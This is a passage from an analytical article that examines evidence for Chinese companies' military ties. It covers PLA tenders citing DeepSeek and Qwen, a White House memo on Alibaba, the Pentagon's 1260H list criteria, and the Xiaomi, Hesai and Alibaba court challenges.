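Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one that referred to Qwen. Cheung and Lau counted dozens of documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, which they note is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. According to TVB News' *US official* (2025), DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in PLA procurement records. The three figures probably differ because one counts references and the others count documents, and because nobody has the complete records.

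The requests are often plainly military. McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe one for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". They also found requests for Alibaba and iFlytek models. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a companion study of what the PLA asks to buy, also reports that the PLA uses Chinese language models.

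A request shows what the PLA wants, but not who supplied it or whether it arrived. In one of McFaul and Bresnick's examples, a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to support research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. If the order had gone through, the seller of the chips would have been a military supplier, but DeepSeek and Alibaba would not, because the laboratory could have downloaded their models for free.

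The companies that win the DeepSeek tenders are mostly integrators, which build working systems around another company's model. Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of these contracts, and 100 Trust won one of the largest. A contract award can overstate what the PLA gets. QOSHE reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding documents.

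The PLA's use of a company's model is poor evidence that the company sold it to the PLA. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA also uses models from the American companies Meta and OpenAI, but people don't generally infer from this that Meta has a contract with the Chinese military.

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official made a more serious accusation against DeepSeek, telling Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and that this went beyond open-source access, the Taipei Times reported. A department spokesperson repeated the charge of willing support that October. DeepSeek would be a supplier in the ordinary sense if its engineers had adapted a model for a PLA unit under an agreement. The procurement notices that mention DeepSeek do not establish this, because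 an integrator could have done all the work alone. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions about military use of its models, and neither did Norinco, the arms conglomerate that unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February 2025. Alibaba did not respond to a question about military use of Qwen.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gives technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States, an accusation that has little to do with Qwen. The memo contained declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. It also alleged that Alibaba gives customer data, including payment records and IP addresses, to the Chinese authorities and the PLA, according to Hürriyet Daily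 News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*.

Alibaba responded this time, telling reporters that "the assertions and innuendos in the article are completely false" and questioning the motive behind an anonymous leak.

The two allegations describe different conduct. Technical support for a military operation would be a service to the PLA, and a contract for it would make Alibaba a much more direct supplier than any use of a downloaded model would. Handing over customer data could be just as damaging to the people concerned, but a company might do it because the law requires it, without selling anything.

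The public has little evidence with which to judge the White House memo's claim that Alibaba has ties to the Chinese military. The Financial Times could not verify the memo's claims. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted that the memo gave no details of the American targets and that the newspaper's report did not specify which operations or capabilities were involved. Intelligence agencies may well know of dealings that never appear in a tender, so the lack of a matching contract does not refute the memo. But outsiders can look up iFlytek Digital's translation contract and see what the PLA bought, and nothing comparable is public for Alibaba.

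## What the Pentagon's list counts as a military tie

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Unitree to its list of "Chinese military companies". The Pentagon has to publish this list, and it gave a short reason for each company, whereas the White House memo on Alibaba contained nothing that outsiders could check. Several companies have challenged the Pentagon's reasons in court.

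### Two routes onto the list

The 1260H list, named after a section of the 2021 defence act, replaced one that Congress ordered in a 1999 defence act. According to CSET, lawmakers wanted Americans to know whether their tax dollars were "funding the People's Liberation Army." The 1260H list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

*Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the sensor maker Hesai, quotes the original wording of Section 1260H. A company qualified if the PLA or another body under the Central Military Commission owned or controlled it, or if it acted for them "in an official or unofficial capacity". It also qualified if it was "a military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". In either case, it had to be "engaged in providing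 commercial services, manufacturing, producing, or exporting", which describes almost any business.

Congress listed eight kinds of contributor:

- companies "knowingly receiving assistance" from China's government or ruling party, where the help comes from scientific or technical programmes "initiated under the Chinese military industrial planning apparatus"
- companies "affiliated with" MIIT, "including research partnerships and projects"
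- companies receiving "assistance, operational direction or policy guidance" from SASTIND
- companies that China's State Council defines as a "defense enterprise"
- companies "residing in or affiliated with a military-civil fusion enterprise zone", or receiving government assistance through one
- companies with military production licences
- companies that advertise on military procurement platforms
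- "any other entities the Secretary determines is appropriate"

These range from good evidence of defence work, such as a military production licence, to poor evidence, such as an address in a development zone. The original text comes closest to defining "affiliated" with the words "including research partnerships and projects". Those words suggest that Congress meant something looser than ownership, but they do not make clear whether being regulated by a ministry counts.

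Congress amended the law in December 2024. Under the current version, as summarised in WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a company can qualify through affiliation as well as ownership or control, even if it is not a military-civil fusion contributor. The Pentagon now applies the affiliation test to ties with SASAC, MIIT, SASTIND and the security services as well as the PLA. For Huawei, it cites only an indirect affiliation with SASAC and a direct one with MIIT.

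### The June 2026 list

The Pentagon had published a nearly identical list in February and then withdrawn it. The one notable difference DLA Piper (2026) found was that the June version kept two memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT. The Department of War's *DOW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies*, issued under the Pentagon's new name, gives a total of 188 entities, made up of 80 companies and their subsidiaries.

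Listing does not impose sanctions, but since June 30 the Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with listed companies or subsidiaries they control. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expected this to have little immediate effect, given the kinds of companies on the list. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reported that the restrictions should extend in 2027 to listed companies' products bought through other suppliers. Holland & Knight (2026) also warned of risks under export controls and a greater chance of limits on American investment. Section 851 of the 2025 defence act separately bars the Pentagon from doing business with firms that lobby for a listed company.

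The table gives the reasons for nine companies, from the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026).

| Company | Ownership or affiliation | Reason for calling it a contributor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| BYD | Directly and indirectly affiliated with SASAC, indirectly with MIIT | Affiliated with MIIT; in or affiliated with a fusion zone |
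| Unitree | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC | State assistance through Little Giant status |
| Hikvision | Indirectly owned by SASAC, directly affiliated with the PLA | State funding through "Single Champion" status |
| Huawei | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC, directly with MIIT | None given |
| Tencent | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None given |
| Geosun (navigation) | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC, SASTIND and the PLA | Military production licence |
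| AVIC (military aircraft) | Directly owned and controlled by SASAC | Affiliated with SASAC and SASTIND |

None of the 80 entries cites a contract with the PLA or a sale to it. Only 24 name the PLA, and only Geosun's cites a military production licence. Even the entry for AVIC, which builds China's fighter aircraft, doesn't name the PLA. The Pentagon gives its legal grounds for listing a company, not everything it knows, so a short entry doesn't show that the company's military ties are weak.

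A company's absence from the list is also weak evidence that it has no military ties. Neither DeepSeek nor iFlytek Digital is on it, though iFlytek Digital won more of the AI contracts in the Georgetown study than any other nontraditional vendor. They may be absent because they don't operate in the United States, which is the reason the Pentagon gave for removing companies in June, according to USC. The published list also omits anything classified.

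The Pentagon's reasons can leave a company's military tie unclear, as with Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. In 2020 the Pentagon put Hikvision on the earlier list, as a company that the Chinese military owned or controlled. Hikvision called this "baseless" and said that it had never taken part in research for military applications, TechCentral reported. The claim of state ownership is more relevant here than it would be for a phone carrier, because Hikvision's controlling shareholder belongs to CETC, the military electronics conglomerate. The claimed direct affiliation with the PLA would matter even more, but the Pentagon does not say whether it is, for example, a supply contract or a joint laboratory. A supply contract would not contradict Hikvision's denial, which concerned research and not sales.

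Unitree's Little Giant status is weaker evidence because the designation is not in itself a military tie. The Pentagon can use it partly because its test is now broader. Under the original law, the assistance had to come through efforts "initiated under" the military planning apparatus, but under the June notice it only has to be "related to" that apparatus or further its objectives.

### From MIIT to the defence industrial base

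The Pentagon calls Alibaba and Baidu contributors to the defence industrial base on the grounds that they are affiliated with MIIT, which oversees the defence industry.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) does defence work, but it is also the ordinary regulator of civilian technology companies. A company's tie to MIIT is evidence of a military link only if it involves the ministry's defence work.

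Whether Alibaba is "affiliated" with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology depends on what the word covers. A joint research project would count under the original wording. If holding an ordinary licence also counted, nearly every internet company in China, including American ones, would be affiliated. The Pentagon has not published the facts behind its claim, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of tie it means.

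Even a real affiliation with MIIT would not show that a company contributes to the defence industry, since the two might only work together on standards for shopping apps. The Pentagon argued in the Hesai case that any company that meets one of the eight definitions automatically contributes to the defence industrial base. Judge Paul Friedman rejected this because it would make the words "to the Chinese defense industrial base" meaningless. Yet the published reasons for Alibaba and Baidu also treat a tie to MIIT as a contribution to the defence industrial base, without naming any product or technology. The Pentagon may have explained the connection in an unpublished memorandum, as it eventually did for Hesai.

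The claim that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with SASAC has a similar weakness. SASAC owns both phone carriers and missile makers, and a joint venture with a carrier would be much weaker evidence of a military tie than one with a missile maker.

### The case for a broad list

The Pentagon's defenders can reply that the list was not meant to cover only suppliers. In January 2024, the Pentagon said that military-civil fusion lets the PLA acquire technology and expertise from companies and universities that "appear to be civilian entities" (UPI, 2024). If that is the danger, a published contract would appear only after the technology had reached the military, and a classified contract would never appear.

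A government lawyer at the Hesai hearing gave a different purpose, saying the concern was more about protecting the US government's own supply chain than about China "getting ahead of us militarily". That is a sensible reason for the Pentagon not to buy a Chinese company's sensors or cloud services. But it would apply equally to a company that had never dealt with the PLA, so it gives little support to the label "military company".

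In a December 2025 letter, nine Republican committee and subcommittee chairs, led by the chairman of the House China committee, asked the Pentagon to add companies including Unitree, RoboSense, Xiaomi and DeepSeek to its list (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). They pointed out that PLA troops had used a rifle-carrying Unitree robot dog in a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, and that a sensor from another company, LeiShen, had appeared on an armoured vehicle in China's 2025 Victory Day parade. These cases show military use, which the June notice doesn't do for Alibaba or Baidu, but they don't show who sold the equipment to the PLA.

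Other items in the letter are much weaker evidence of military ties. The chairs cited a lecture that the head of WuXi Biologics gave alongside a PLA general, and Xiaomi's grants to young academics at universities that include two of the Seven Sons. The Pentagon later listed Unitree and RoboSense, but not Xiaomi, DeepSeek or LeiShen.

The letter is also the clearest evidence that American officials have used ASPI's data in this debate. RoboSense, which makes laser sensors, was founded by graduates of Harbin Institute of Technology, and the chairs cited ASPI's tracker as evidence of the university's military ties. ASPI's evidence on Harbin is strong, but a founder's degree is very weak evidence of whom the company now supplies. When the Pentagon listed RoboSense, it gave affiliation with the PLA as the reason and did not mention Harbin.

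There is no comparable sign that the Pentagon or the courts relied on ASPI. The June notice names no sources. The evidence Friedman considered about Hesai's contribution to the defence industry came from a company database, a trade website, a news article and Chinese government material.

### What the courts have required

In March 2021, a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi, and the court later set the designation aside. According to Moolenaar and colleagues, the Pentagon had failed to show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. The judge also refused to accept that making a product with both civilian and military uses was enough to justify designation. But the case arose under the 1999 law, which did not mention military-civil fusion, so it is only of limited help to companies on the current list.

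Hesai fared worse. The Shanghai company makes lidar, a laser sensor that lets self-driving cars map their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024 solely for its affiliation with MIIT. Hesai sued, and that October the Pentagon removed the company and immediately relisted it on four grounds. In July 2025 Friedman upheld the new decision without ruling on the MIIT affiliation. He found that Hesai was a contributor because it had built or planned facilities in two zones that promote military-civil fusion. Hesai objected that Volvo, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud business would qualify too. Friedman answered that under the plain words of the law, residence in a zone was enough to make a company a contributor.

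Friedman still had to decide whether Hesai contributed to the defence industrial base. Hesai argued that a company did so only if it supplied the government or military for defence purposes. The Pentagon argued that making any dual-use product was enough. Friedman thought Hesai's reading too narrow and the Pentagon's too broad, since virtually everything has some military use. He decided that a company contributes if its product or technology has "substantial military application or benefit", even if the Chinese military neither buys nor uses it.

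The evidence that met this test was thin. Hesai's database profile did not contain the word "military", and the trade article did not mention Hesai. The government's lawyer acknowledged that the finding rested mainly on one Defense One article about Chinese lidar. Friedman also gave some weight to two research projects that Hesai had done for Chinese government agencies. The Pentagon did not have to prove that it was more likely right than wrong, and judges defer to it heavily on national security.

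Friedman cited a report that lidar from Ouster, an American competitor of Hesai, had apparently turned up on modified Russian or Chinese military vehicles. This is good evidence that armies can use lidar. The report does not indicate that Hesai sells lidar to armies, but Friedman did not need to find that it did.

The drone maker DJI lost its case in September 2025, when a judge upheld its listing because of its contributions to the Chinese defence industrial base. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, reported that DJI was appealing.

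### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in San Jose, California, on June 23, 2026. The company told the court that it had an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. It argued that every company operating in China, including American ones, had to comply with MIIT's rules, and wrote in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate." CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* reported that BYD and Baidu also denied any basis for their listing. WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company, filed its own suit in Washington and blamed "political pressure" for its listing.

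Alibaba also claimed that the Pentagon had violated its rights to due process and free speech, according to *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (Dang, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The free speech claim concerns the lobbying law. Lobbyists who had represented Alibaba for years told the company they had to stop, because otherwise their other clients would have lost Pentagon contracts.

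Alibaba's court victories so far concern only the Pentagon's lobbying ban. On July 5 a judge temporarily stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the ban against the company, and on October 26 the court granted a preliminary injunction that did the same. Morningstar reported in *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) that the court will decide separately whether to remove Alibaba from the list. The court had not ruled on that by late October.

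To get off the list, Alibaba will probably have to defeat the claims about both MIIT and SASAC. The Pentagon evidently regards affiliation as enough, since it listed Huawei and Tencent without calling either a contributor. Friedman's reasoning does not bind a court in California, but if the judge there adopts it, Alibaba's cloud computing and AI models could easily count as technology with a substantial military application. The judge could then uphold the listing without deciding whether Alibaba has ever sold anything to the PLA.
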